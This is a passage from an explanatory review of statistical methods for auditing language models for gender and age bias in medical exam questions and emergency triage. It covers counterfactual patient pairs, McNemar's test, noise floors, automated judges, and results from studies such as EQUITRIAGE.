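| Heart disease with these symptoms (60% of cases) | 6 | 240 |
| Muscle strain with these symptoms (20% of cases) | 198 | 120 |
| Chance of heart disease, given the symptoms | 3% | 67% |

The symptoms are three times as common in heart disease as in a strain at both ages, yet the most likely diagnosis is a strain at 25 and heart disease at 70. A model that gives both patients the same diagnosis is wrong about one of them. If both patients also have a test result that is 100 times as common in heart disease as in a strain, the chance of heart disease rises to about 75% at 25 and 99.5% at 70. Heart disease is then the right diagnosis for both, so an audit can safely use the question to check whether changing the patient's age changes the model's answer.

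Many exam questions include a decisive finding of this kind, so the correct diagnosis may stay the same even if the patient's age changes a lot. Answers to questions about what to do next are more likely to change with age. Two patients with the same cancer may need different treatment at 45 and 85, because the older one is more likely to have weak kidneys or a heart that can't tolerate surgery.

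The same formula applies to gender, and for diseases such as lupus the starting odds differ a lot between men and women. But for most diseases that affect both sexes, the odds differ much less between men and women than between the young and the old. The risk of most cancers rises many times over between 25 and 75. Age also changes what the evidence means. A heart rate of 130 is ordinary in a newborn but worrying in an adult at rest, and older people are less likely to have chest pain during a heart attack. So changing a patient's age can change both ratios on the right side of the formula, even if the description of the symptoms stays the same.

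A word list can flag many conditions limited to one sex, because the vignette names an organ or hormone involved, but few words reliably mark a case as dependent on age. Auditors could make smaller age changes, such as from 57 to 59, which would seldom affect the right answer but would also seldom reveal bias. Wider gaps, as in the experiment that gives the same headache symptoms to patients aged 25, 38 and 65, are large enough to show an effect, but part of that effect may be medically appropriate.

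### What strict filtering removes

Filtering out every question where age or sex matters makes the remaining results easier to interpret, but it removes conditions where biased reasoning may be most likely. For example, a strict filter might exclude heart disease because its frequency differs between men and women, even though studies have found that women get less urgent care for it.

Part of the problem is that sex can be relevant to a question without changing the right answer. In the chest pain example, suppose the patients are 50 and, again for illustration, that the chance of heart disease before hearing the symptoms is 40% for men and 30% for women. The symptoms raise these to 67% and 56%. Heart disease is still the more likely diagnosis for both, so the label is invariant. If a model acted as though the starting chance for women were 10%, it would arrive at 25% and diagnose a muscle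 strain, dangerously exaggerating a real difference. An auditor who excluded every question where sex was relevant would miss this mistake.

Filtering can exclude a large share of the cases. In one of Gourabathina and colleagues' datasets, made up of messages from cancer patients, only 59 of 100 cases went into the gender comparison. Rawat and colleagues' filter removed almost half of the questions in a general medical exam. Filtering is still reasonable for the headline figure, because a changed answer to a mislabeled question doesn't show whether the model is biased. But auditors could also run the excluded questions and report the results separately, with a doctor's view of what the answer should be for each patient.

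Some auditors avoid filtering by writing new cases. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used 50 clinician-written vignettes across 44 specialties and subspecialties. The vignettes were designed from standard texts and guidelines so that the patient's sex would be uninformative at the start of the diagnostic process. Because the cases were new, the models were also less likely to have seen them in training. Four models each listed the five most likely diagnoses. At a temperature of 0.5, between 58% and 78% of the male and female lists differed by at least one diagnosis.

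This result may overstate the bias, because a list of five diagnoses is a demanding test of label invariance. Even if the leading diagnosis is the same for both sexes, the fourth or fifth may differ. For lower abdominal pain, for example, a twisted ovary belongs on a woman's list but not on a man's. Tsintsiper and colleagues also compared ten runs of the male version with ten of the female version, and two sets of ten runs on the male version alone might also have produced somewhat different lists.

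### Asking physicians to answer both versions

Gourabathina and colleagues supplemented their word list with a check by physicians. Ten physicians answered the same questions as the models about whether the patient could manage at home, needed to be seen in person, and needed a test or referral. Three of them read each version of a case, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. This is better than asking an expert whether gender should matter, because it shows what doctors recommend when nobody has drawn their attention to gender.

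The physicians' majority recommendation changed in roughly 10% to 23% of the gender-edited cases, depending on the question and the type of edit. Some of those changes may be warranted differences that the word list missed. Others may reflect the physicians' own bias, or disagreement between two groups of three doctors about a borderline patient. The study design can't separate these explanations.

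Gourabathina and colleagues then repeated the analysis using only the cases where the physicians' majority had stayed the same. With gender edits and tone changes combined, the models' accuracy still fell, by 1.3 points for MedGemma and by up to 14.2 points for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, while the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points. This is good evidence, though not proof, that warranted differences don't explain all of the changes in the models' answers, at least for these fairly old models. As Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge, two patients can both need a clinic visit but need different care once they get there.

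The check also shares a weakness with the GPT-4 filter. If doctors tend to order tests for men but send women with the same symptoms home, their majority answer will differ between the male and female versions of the case, and the restricted analysis will exclude it. If a model learned the same habit from medical text, the analysis would miss it in those cases.

Another form of expert review keeps every question and has people judge each pair of answers. *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024) asks raters whether the ideal answers to two related questions would differ, how the model's answers differ, and whether bias is present. Questions about heart disease can stay in such an audit because a rater can accept some difference between the answers and still object to its size. But each pair needs a skilled rater, and raters who see a fluent explanation for treating two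 patients differently may find it more convincing than they should.

### Listing the warranted differences in advance

Auditors can reduce that risk by writing down, before they see any results, which differences they'll accept. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, do this in FairMedAgent, a tool for testing AI systems that carry out several clinical steps in a row. For each combination of a patient characteristic and a task, their registry can list one direction of difference as clinically defensible. The tool reports differences in that direction without counting them as bias, but differences in the other direction still count.

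For patients with limited English, for instance, the registry allows more referrals and earlier follow-up appointments, because misunderstandings put these patients at greater risk, but it counts fewer referrals as possible bias. Exempting differences in both directions would excuse the disparities that the audit is meant to find. The registry does not exempt differences in pain relief or urgency based on insurance, or stigmatising language in the notes based on any characteristic.

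The registry specifies which way a difference may go but sets no limit on its size, so the exaggerated sex difference in the chest pain example could be classed as defensible. Bellibatlu and colleagues also plan to define a band of acceptable actions for each case, so that auditors can tell when a model has made a clinical mistake and when it has chosen between two reasonable options based on who the patient is. Clinicians haven't finished reviewing those bands. One geriatrician has looked at four drafts, two of them outside her specialty. Bellibatlu and colleagues based the registry on their own judgement.

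Age isn't in the registry. Emergency departments sometimes treat older patients as less urgent than they are, and hospitals sometimes give aggressive treatment to people at the end of life. Bellibatlu and colleagues consider both documented harms, and accepting a difference in either direction would hide one of them. If a model sends fewer 90-year-olds than 50-year-olds to intensive care, someone still has to review the cases and decide which of those decisions were right.

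## Scoring a pair and separating bias from noise

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 variant pairs, each with a male version, a female version and one correct answer that holds for both. Let $b$ be the number of pairs where the model gets only the male version right, and $c$ the number where it gets only the female version right. In another $w$ pairs it gets both wrong but picks different wrong options. With $n$ pairs in total:

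$$\text{accuracy gap} = \frac{b-c}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{b+c+w}{n}$$

The accuracy gap subtracts the changes that hurt one group from the changes that hurt the other, so the two can cancel out. The flip rate counts every change but can't show which group the changes hurt. Two invented models show the difference.

| 1,000 pairs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the male version right | 40 | 60 |
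| Only the female version right | 40 | 20 |
| Accuracy gap | 0 | 4 points, men ahead |
| Flip rate | at least 8% | at least 8% |
| McNemar's test, $z$ | 0 | 4.47 |
| p-value | 1 | 0.000008 |

The flip rates are "at least" 8% because the table leaves out $w$, the switches between two wrong options.

McNemar's test is the usual directional test for paired results of this kind. It ignores the pairs where the model got both versions right or both wrong. If gender had no effect on accuracy, each of the other 80 pairs would be as likely to favour the man as the woman, like a coin toss. The test measures how far the split is from even:

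$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

For Model B this is 40 divided by the square root of 80, or 4.47. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about eight times in a million. Model A's even split gives no sign of a gap but doesn't rule one out, because the 95% interval for its gap runs from about 1.8 points in favour of women to 1.8 points in favour of men.

The test also works without an answer key. In a triage audit, $b$ could be the number of pairs where the woman gets the less urgent recommendation, and $c$ the number where the man does. A $b$ much larger than $c$ would show that the model treats women as less urgent, but not which recommendation in each pair was right.

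### Why the pairing matters

An auditor who compares the two accuracy scores as if they came from separate sets of questions loses information. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined 40 comparisons between models that had answered the same questions, and found that the formula for separate samples required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired formula. Ahmed and Sadka seem to have lost power this way, since their p-value of 0.219 for gender is exactly what an unpaired test gives.

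Mixing paired and independent-sample methods can also produce inconsistent results. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports 52 biases of 1.5 to 6.0 points, detected with McNemar's test on 766 to 2,500 pairs. For 17 of them, the 95% interval around the effect includes zero, probably because the study calculated its intervals with a method for independent samples.

When few pairs change, the result also depends on the version of the test. The formula above uses an approximation, while the exact version calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, describe a study of 21 children in which seven changed in one direction and one in the other. The approximate test gives a p-value of 0.034 and the exact test gives 0.070. They consider the exact test too cautious and recommend a compromise called mid-p,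 which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value, giving 0.039. Auditors should choose a version before they see the results, because the choice can decide whether a finding counts as significant.

No version of the test has much power when only a few pairs change. If five pairs change and all five favour men, the exact p-value is still 0.0625, above the usual 0.05 threshold. In Shaier and colleagues' comparison of neutral and female questions, six answers changed between right and wrong, so all six would have had to change in the same direction for the result to reach significance.

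### How often a model disagrees with itself

A flip rate of 8% means that 80 out of 1,000 answers changed when the auditor changed the gender in the prompt. Some of those answers would have changed even if the auditor had sent the same prompt twice. The rate at which answers change between identical prompts is the instability floor.

In August and September 2026, Bellibatlu and colleagues measured the noise floor, which is how often identical runs disagree. They used FairMedAgent, which takes a model through triage, test ordering, reassessment, prescribing and documentation for each patient. They ran each of 16 invented vignettes through the whole process ten times without changing anything, and scored six yes-or-no actions, including hospital admission and any use of opioids. Ten runs make 45 pairs. If the model admits a patient in seven runs and not in the other three, 21 of the 45 pairs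 disagree, so the floor for that decision is 47%. If it admits the patient every time, the floor is zero.

The main model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave different answers in 374 of 4,320 comparisons, or 8.7% (95% interval 5.6% to 11.7%). The rate ranged from 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. The model received no criteria for when to advise caution, so part of that 17.9% may come from a vague question.

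Of the 96 combinations of vignette and action, 75 produced the same decision in all ten runs, so the other 21 account for the entire noise floor. The floor therefore depends heavily on how many borderline cases the auditor includes. An earlier estimate from only four vignettes was 13.6%.

Across six models, the floor ranged from 2.5% for Qwen3 4B to 23.7% for Phi-3 mini, two small models of almost the same size. An 8% flip rate would be well above the floor for Qwen3 4B but far below it for Phi-3 mini, so auditors need to measure the floor for the model they are testing. Floors from FairMedAgent may also be higher than those for a single exam question, because each later step depends on the model's earlier decisions.

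Identical reruns don't show how a harmless change of wording affects a model's answers. Shaier and colleagues tested this by swapping "patient" for "person". FairMedAgent also has controls for it, including one that changes the patient's eye colour.

### Why the flip rate hides small effects

It's tempting to subtract the floor from the flip rate and call the remainder the effect of gender. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why this fails. Take one vignette and one yes-or-no action, such as admission. The model admits the man with probability $p$ and the woman with probability $q$, and the auditor runs each version once. The answers differ if the model admits only the man or only the woman, so the expected flip rate is:

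$$d = p(1-q) + q(1-p) = p + q - 2pq$$

By the same reasoning, two runs of the male version differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, and two runs of the female version with probability $2q(1-q)$. These are the two floors, and their average is $p + q - p^2 - q^2$. Subtracting this average from $d$ leaves $p^2 - 2pq + q^2$, which is $(p-q)^2$. So:

$$d = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,2p(1-p) + 2q(1-q)\,\right]}_{\text{average floor}} + \underbrace{(p-q)^2}_{\text{effect squared}}$$

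Suppose the model admits the man 30% of the time and the woman 40% of the time. The flip rate is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46. The floors are 0.42 and 0.48, which average 0.45, and the squared effect, 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, accounts for the rest. A ten-point difference in admission rates raises the flip rate by one percentage point, and a five-point difference would raise it by a quarter of a point.

A flip rate no higher than the floor is therefore not evidence that a model is fair, since the rate may not look elevated even when a real effect is present. Auditors need to rerun both versions because the floor depends on which one they rerun. Rerunning only the version with the 40% admission rate would give a floor of 48%, which is above the flip rate of 46%. Rerunning only the other version would give a floor of 42% and make the excess look like four points.

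Squaring also gives more weight to effects concentrated in a few cases. If gender shifts the probability of the model's decision by 50 percentage points in one vignette out of ten, the flip rate across all ten rises by 2.5 points. If it shifts the probability by 5 points in every vignette, the average effect is the same, but the flip rate rises by only 0.25 points. The same problem arises in multiple-choice questions, where the excess is half the sum of the squared differences across the options.

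A directional test is better at finding small, consistent effects because its result depends on the effect, not its square. With enough vignettes, it needs only one run of each version. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated this using the rates they measured for their main model. They shifted every vignette ten points in the same direction, then shifted half of them ten points up and the other half ten points down.

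| Simulated effect | Flip rate, 300 vignettes | McNemar's test significant, 100 vignettes | McNemar's test significant, 300 vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| Ten points, same direction | 12.2% | 44.2% | 94.4% |
| Ten points, opposite directions | 11.7% | 2.1% | 5.2% |

The flip rate rose by 4.4 points in the second row, but the squared effect accounts for only 0.7 points. The rest came from a higher floor, because the shift made some previously settled decisions uncertain.

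The last row shows what the directional test misses. A model might undertreat women with chest pain and overtreat women with headaches, and the test would detect no bias because the two errors cancel. To find such a pattern, an auditor can test each type of complaint separately, or run both versions of each vignette many times and estimate the effect case by case. The second option takes many more model calls, ten times as many if each version is run ten times instead of once.

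### Temperature, seeds and voting

Auditors often try to remove the noise by setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks the most probable token. Bellibatlu and colleagues did this with the four models they ran on their own computer. The noise floor dropped to zero for three of them and from 23.8% to 2.7% for the fourth, Phi-3 mini.

It worked less well for gpt-oss-20b, which ran on servers at the company Groq. That model's floor fell from 10.0% to 2.4%. Commercial servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the makeup of each batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This causes tiny rounding differences, which can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied.

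Some newer models don't let users change the temperature. Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A user's post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, includes an error message in which a GPT-5 model rejected every temperature except the default of 1.

Even where temperature 0 works, it can exaggerate or hide differences between men and women. On a yes-or-no question, the model always gives the more likely answer. If changing the patient's gender raises the probability of yes from 49% to 51%, the answer flips every time. If the change raises it from 10% to 40%, the answer stays no, although a hospital running the same model at its normal setting would see a large difference. An audit should therefore use the same settings as the hospital.

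Another option is to run each version several times and take the majority answer. With five runs, this lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's floor from 8.7% to 5.3%. Voting quickly stabilizes decisions where the model strongly favors one answer, but does little for those near 50–50. It also distorts the difference between versions. If the model gives a particular answer 30% of the time for one version and 40% for the other, a vote of five changes those rates to 16% and 32%, so a gap of 10 points grows to about 15. Rates of 5% and 10% become 0.1% and 0.9%, and the gap almost disappears.

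Young and Matthews tried to cancel out the noise by giving both versions the same seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices. For Google's Gemma 3 12B, changing the patient's stated race or sex changed the decision on strong opioids in 5.7% of pairs with matching seeds. Rerunning an identical prompt with a new seed changed it 17.9% of the time. Matching the seeds removed noise from only the first figure, so the gap between the two doesn't show that identity matters less than chance. When the two patients also had different seeds, the decision changed in 19.3% of pairs.

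That is close to the floor, but it doesn't rule out much. Taken at face value, the remaining excess of 1.4 points matches an effect of about 12 points, since 0.12 squared is roughly 0.014. Matching seeds is also unreliable, because it made no difference for half of the 22 configurations that accepted a seed, including all those with reasoning switched on.

### How many pairs an audit needs

Statistical power is the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For McNemar's test at the usual 5% threshold, the smallest accuracy gap an audit can detect with that power is roughly:

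$$\text{minimum detectable gap} \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{D}{n}}$$

Here $D$ is the share of pairs where the model gets exactly one version right, which is 8% for both invented models. The smallest detectable gap is 2.5 percentage points with 1,000 pairs and 7.9 points with 100 pairs. Detecting a one-point gap takes about 6,300 pairs.

Noise raises these numbers because it increases $D$. If 24% of pairs changed between right and wrong, the minimum for 1,000 pairs would be 4.3 points. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of video question answering, points out that a gain of 3.0 points can therefore be better evidence than one of 3.5 points on the same number of questions. The auditor can estimate $D$ from a small trial run, but a very small one may mislead. An audit would need 184 vignettes to expect 25 changed pairs by chance alone under Bellibatlu and colleagues'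 four-vignette floor, but 289 under their sixteen-vignette floor.

Auditors also need to be careful with sample-size software. Kotawala found that three of five common formulas and tools give half the required number if the user applies the usual adjustment for pairing to a result meant for separate samples.

Running the same cases more often does not replace writing new ones. Young and Matthews ran six of their own cases with five seeds each, which gave 30 pairs for every comparison between two groups of patients. But a model that behaves oddly on one case may do so under all five seeds. If the case is the unit of analysis, the smallest possible p-value with six cases is 0.031, which is not significant after correction for seven comparisons. The paper's conclusions therefore rest mainly on the 50 Q-Pain cases.

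### Correcting for many comparisons

An audit that tests several models, actions and patient groups will find some differences by chance. Out of 100 tests where no real difference exists, about five will have a p-value below 0.05. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method applies that same threshold to the smallest p-value and then relaxes it step by step for the others. A third approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings.

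Of Young and Matthews' 1,386 comparisons, 25 had p-values below 0.05, but none remained significant when they controlled the false discovery rate across the whole study. When they applied Holm's method separately to each set of seven comparisons, six remained significant, all showing higher pain ratings or more opioids for Black patients than for White men. Because the number of significant findings depends on which tests count as one family, auditors should define the families in advance.

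Correcting for multiple tests also reduces statistical power. With a Bonferroni correction for 1,386 tests, an audit would need about three times as many pairs to detect the same gap. Model B's 60-to-20 split would remain significant, but a 50-to-30 split, which has an uncorrected p-value of 0.025, would be far from significant.

To claim that two groups receive the same treatment, an auditor needs an equivalence test. The auditor chooses the largest acceptable difference and checks whether the whole confidence interval falls within it. All 574 of Young and Matthews' differences in pain ratings passed this test with a limit of one point on a scale from 0 to 10. The evidence was weaker for opioids in the Q-Pain cases, where 229 of 238 differences in how often the model offered one passed with a limit of ten percentage points, but only 170 passed with a limit of five. For the other 68, the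 data can't rule out a five-point difference in access to strong pain relief, which would matter to patients.

### Scoring the explanations

*MEDEQUALQA* measures how far a model's explanations change with the patient's pronouns. Its 2,000 original questions each appear once in full and then again with one decisive clinical phrase removed at a time. This produces roughly 23,000 items, each written with the original pronouns, with the gender swapped and with "they", for a total of about 69,000. GPT-4.1 answered the items and explained its reasoning. The similarity score for two explanations is the cosine between their embeddings, so identical explanations would score 1.

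The paper's text gives an average similarity of 0.82, but its table gives 0.844 for original against swapped, 0.847 for swapped against "they", and 0.856 for "they" against original. The paper calls the lowest 5% of pairs, those below about 0.73, a "reasoning instability region". Any set of scores has a lowest 5%, so the existence of this region is not evidence of bias. Two explanations of the same male case might also score 0.85, and the paper reports no repeat runs of identical prompts, so readers can't tell whether 0.85 is low.

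The researchers read 200 pairs from near the cutoff for each comparison and sorted the differences by type. In the comparison of original and swapped versions, they recorded 167 changes in the clinical factor the model emphasised, 166 in the order of its reasoning, 38 in its case for tests or treatment, and 5 in tone. These counts add up to more than 200, so some pairs must have had several labels.

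The comparison can't show the direction of a gender bias either, because the original and swapped questions each include both men and women. An audit of explanations could avoid this by sorting each pair into male and female versions before comparing them.

*MEDEQUALQA* emphasises changes in reasoning behind a stable diagnosis, but in three of its four printed examples the final answer changed too. For instance, a three-year-old with breathing trouble got an asthma inhaler medicine in one version and a procedure to remove an inhaled object in the other. The fourth pair, about a sore throat, differed only in style. If all four examples came from the sample that the researchers read, their similarity scores were almost the same, because that sample covered only a narrow band around the cutoff. In that case, the score hardly distinguished a change in treatment from a change in style. A flip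 rate would have separated them, but the paper doesn't report one.

Long explanations make similarity scores even less sensitive to differences in meaning. Two answers to a multiple-choice question both restate the symptoms and discuss the same options, so most of their text is similar even if they reach opposite conclusions. A single "not" or a different dose may barely change the score.

The prompts may also be flawed. In the breathing example, one explanation describes the chest X-ray as not shown, while the other reports its findings. The model may have overlooked the result in one version, but the two prompts may also have contained different clinical facts. If so, the pronouns did not cause the change of treatment.

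### Automated judges

Auditors often use a second language model to judge whether a difference between two free-text answers matters, because tens of thousands of pairs are too many for clinicians to read. The judge model receives both answers with instructions and reports whether one patient got worse advice or whether an explanation relies on a stereotype. Unlike a similarity score, it can detect that one patient got a lower dose.

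Even a fairly accurate judge can give a badly wrong total when bias is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 pairs contain real bias. The judge catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, which is 49 pairs. The audit then reports bias in 6.7% of pairs when the true figure is 2%, and nearly three-quarters of the flagged pairs are false alarms. These mistakes will largely cancel in a directional test if the judge makes them equally often for men and women, but not if it shares the tested model's bias, in which case it may also fail to flag the biased answers.

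The judge may also react to the word "woman." Auditors can check this by hiding the patient's gender before the judge reads the answers, though this will make the judge miss some stereotypes. They can present the two answers in both orders and run the judge repeatedly, since the judge has its own instability floor. GPT-4o mini may have made a different mistake in *Beyond Accuracy*, where it attributed changes to stereotypes even though a false age in the prompt could explain them. These checks would not catch that mistake because a judge that sees only the answers has no information about what else changed in the question.

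Auditors should therefore have clinicians score a random sample of the pairs, including some that the judge didn't flag, and publish how often the clinicians and the judge agree. It helps to include pairs with a known result, such as one where the woman's dose was deliberately lowered and one where the two answers differ only in wording. The clinicians will disagree with each other on some pairs, and how often they do is a realistic standard for the judge.

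Young and Matthews avoided the problem by making each model fill in fixed fields for the pain rating and the opioid decision, so a script could compare the answers without judgement. They acknowledge that short, structured answers may suppress a bias that free text would reveal. Each model also wrote a one-sentence explanation, which they saved but didn't analyse.

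## What gender probes have found

Swapping the patient's gender in an exam question usually changes a model's accuracy little. The largest gap Rawat and colleagues found with DiversityMedQA was 1.7 percentage points, and the gender-only gaps in Benkirane and colleagues' CPV were 0.5 and 1.5 points. FairMedQA found much larger gaps, but in versions with added background descriptions. Audits of triage and open-ended diagnosis often report bigger effects. One model changed its triage decision in 43.8% of pairs, and another referred 97% of young men but only 7% of young women with the same headache to the emergency room.

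### Triage decisions in five models

Young and Matthews built EQUITRIAGE, published in May 2026, from records of emergency visits to Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital. Each vignette gives a patient's name, age, gender, main complaint, vital signs, history and medicines. The names are invented because the records contain none. The model assigns a level on the Emergency Severity Index, from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). In each of the 9,346 pairs, the swapped version changes the gender word and replaces the name with one typical of the other gender and the same race. The sample covers the five urgency levels and eight types of complaint about evenly, so it includes a far larger share of critically ill patients than a real emergency department sees.

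Five models rated every vignette at temperature 0. The three middle columns in the table follow from the published flip rates and ratios.

| Model | Flip rate | Woman rated less urgent | Man rated less urgent | Difference in points | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 4.4 | 2.15 (1.90–2.44) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 1.7 | 1.34 (1.19–1.52) |
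| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 0.5 | 1.11 (0.98–1.27) |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% | −0.5 | 0.92 (0.82–1.03) |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% | −1.8 | 0.92 (0.87–0.98) |

DeepSeek and Gemini rated women as less urgent more often than men, while GPT-4.1 Nano and Mistral showed little difference. Nemotron rated men as less urgent slightly more often than women. Young and Matthews correctly call Nemotron's asymmetry small compared with its flip rate, but at 1.8 points it is about as large as Gemini's.

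The tilt was strongest for chest pain. DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in 91 chest pain pairs and the man as less urgent in 10, and Gemini's ratio was 4.8 to 1. If the eight complaint types had equal shares of the pairs, DeepSeek's net tilt for chest pain was about seven percentage points. Young and Matthews had expected psychiatric cases to show a strong effect too, but the ratios were only 1.45 to 1 for DeepSeek and 1.20 to 1 for Gemini.

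The audit can't show which rating in a pair was right. Heart disease is less common in women than in men of the same age, so a small difference might be warranted. A lopsided ratio shows that the model's ratings usually differ in the same direction, but it doesn't measure the size of the differences. The triage nurse's original rating can't show which rating was right either, because it may contain the same bias.

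### How much of the flipping is noise

Before running the audit, Young and Matthews decided to attribute flip rates below 5% to random variation. They then ran 500 vignettes through Gemini twice. The results differed between runs in two of the 499 usable pairs, which puts the instability floor at 0.4%. This control covered only Gemini and used a different hosting service from the main audit.

Another part of the audit gives a rough noise floor for all five models. In one condition, the prompts left out the patient's name, age and gender and replaced any remaining pronouns with "they". The two prompts in a pair should then be identical, so any difference between the answers is noise.

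| Model | Flip rate with gender shown | Flip rate with name, age and gender hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% |

Young and Matthews present these figures as the results of a remedy that worked for Gemini and GPT-4.1 Nano, had no effect on DeepSeek and made Nemotron worse. A simpler reading is that DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron often give different answers to identical prompts, even at temperature 0. The estimate is imperfect because removing the patient's age could itself make a model less certain, but it undercuts the audit's conclusion that all five models change their answers with gender more than chance would explain. On flip rates alone, the evidence of a gender effect is clear for Gemini and fairly good for GPT-4.1 Nano.

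DeepSeek still has the strongest bias of the five models, because its flips hurt women more than twice as often as men. Its flip rate is no higher than its floor, so an auditor who compared only the flip rate with the floor would have missed the bias.

### The name or the gender word

The main test changed two cues at once. To separate them, Young and Matthews ran DeepSeek and Gemini again on all 9,346 cases, changing only the gender word and pronouns in one run and only the name in another. The new name matched the original in gender and race, such as Aaliyah for Keisha.

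| What changed | DeepSeek flip rate | DeepSeek ratio | Gemini flip rate | Gemini ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and gender | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.7% | 1.34 |
| Gender only | 11.0% | 1.57 | 19.2% | 1.00 |
| Name only | 9.9% | 1.02 | 18.5% | 0.82 |

For DeepSeek, changing only the gender word produces a net tilt of about 2.4 points, compared with 4.4 when the name changes too. Changing only the name produces no net tilt. A matching name therefore seems to strengthen the effect of the gender word. Leaving in a name that contradicts the new gender, as in "Keisha, 59-year-old male", may also weaken that effect.

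Oddly, changing one cue flipped more of Gemini's answers than changing both. Young and Matthews suggest that a matching name stabilises the model's answers, and that Gemini's bias arises only from the combination of cues. The hosting service is a likelier cause of the high flip rates. Young and Matthews ran Gemini's single-cue tests on a different service from the main audit, and apparently compared the results with the original answers from the main run. If the two services sometimes answer the same prompt differently, every single-cue test would show extra flips. A third test on the second service, which removed both cues, also flipped 18.0% of answers, and it would be a coincidence for three such different edits to have nearly the same effect. Running the unedited vignettes on the second service would show whether it caused the extra flips. DeepSeek's results are better evidence because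 all its tests used one service.

### Why a well-calibrated model can still be biased

Young and Matthews also checked calibration, meaning whether a given triage level predicts the same outcome for women and men. Of the patients DeepSeek put at level 2, the hospital admitted 58% of the women and 57% of the men (counting transfers and deaths as admissions). DeepSeek's largest gap between women and men at any level was 1.3 percentage points, tied with Gemini's for the smallest of the five models.

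This doesn't contradict the paired results. Calibration compares the average outcomes of everyone at a level, so moving a few borderline patients barely changes it. Suppose 1,000 women belong at level 2 and the hospital would admit 58% of them. A biased model moves 44 of them down to level 3, and half of the 44 need admission. The admission rate among the 956 women left at level 2 rises only to 58.4%. A hospital that monitored only calibration would see nothing wrong, although 44 women would wait longer than men with identical symptoms.

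### What a model learns from nurses' records

In *A Counterfactual LLM Framework for Detecting Human Biases*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) used a language model to detect bias in human triage. They took records of more than 150,000 admissions to Bordeaux University Hospital and trained Mistral NeMo 12B on half of them to predict the urgency score the nurse had given. A second language model then swapped the patient's gender in the other half, and the trained model scored both versions of each record.

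When the patient's gender was changed from man to woman, 4.9% of scores became less urgent and 3.6% became more urgent, a net shift of 1.3 percentage points towards less urgent. When it was changed from woman to man, the net shift was 0.8 points towards more urgent. The two shifts average about 1.1 points against women. The paper's discussion uses 1.1%, but its abstract gives 2.1%, which matches the sum of the two shifts. EQUITRIAGE quotes the 2.1% figure.

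Guerra-Adames and colleagues repeated the method on records from the Boston hospital that EQUITRIAGE used, and found a tilt of about 2.2 points against women in a model trained to imitate the hospital's nurses. That is between Gemini's 1.7 points and DeepSeek's 4.4, although the two studies sampled different mixes of patients. The other three models in EQUITRIAGE had almost no tilt or tilted the other way, so general-purpose models don't simply reproduce the nurses' bias.

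One check in the Bordeaux study shows how an edit can distort a result. Guerra-Adames and colleagues removed the sex field from the records and changed only the gendered words in the notes. Scores became more urgent by a net 10.3 points when the edit changed men to women and by 12.3 points when it changed women to men. A gender bias would move the scores in opposite directions, so most of this shift probably came from having a language model rewrite the notes. An auditor who had tested only one direction could have mistaken it for a very large gender effect.

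The gender difference was clearest for patients seen by female nurses and close to zero for those seen by male nurses, who saw far fewer patients. The same team's earlier analysis, *Uncovering Judgment Biases in Emergency Triage* (Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues, 2025), also found more bias when patients reported more pain and less when nurses had more experience. The team argues that an artefact of the model wouldn't vary with the nurse. That is reasonable, although the records leave out much of what a nurse sees. The team also warns against reading much into the size of the effect, which averages about a hundredth of a triage level per patient.

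Sex may also matter in combination with race. In *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025) varied patients' sex and race in emergency cases and found that language models favoured some groups over others in specific clinical contexts.

### Guessing the patient's sex and listing diagnoses

Tsintsiper and colleagues ran three experiments on their 50 vignettes, with ten runs of each. In the first, they removed the patient's sex and asked four models to guess it. At a temperature of 0.5, GPT-4o mini answered "female" 70% of the time, DeepSeek 61%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 59% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 36%. All four called every psychiatry, rheumatology and haematology patient a woman and every cardiology and urology patient a man.

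These 100% figures sound more extreme than they are. With fifty vignettes across 44 specialties, most specialties have only one or two, so "every cardiology patient" may be one fictional patient whose gender the model guessed ten times. A forced choice also exaggerates small leanings. A model that assigns a slightly higher probability to "male" can give that answer every time, and for many heart conditions it would be the better guess.

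In the next experiment the models could decline to guess. GPT-4o mini, which had skewed most towards women, declined every time. Claude declined in 84% of cases, Gemini in 80% and DeepSeek in 58%. Much of the skew in the first experiment therefore came from requiring the models to answer.

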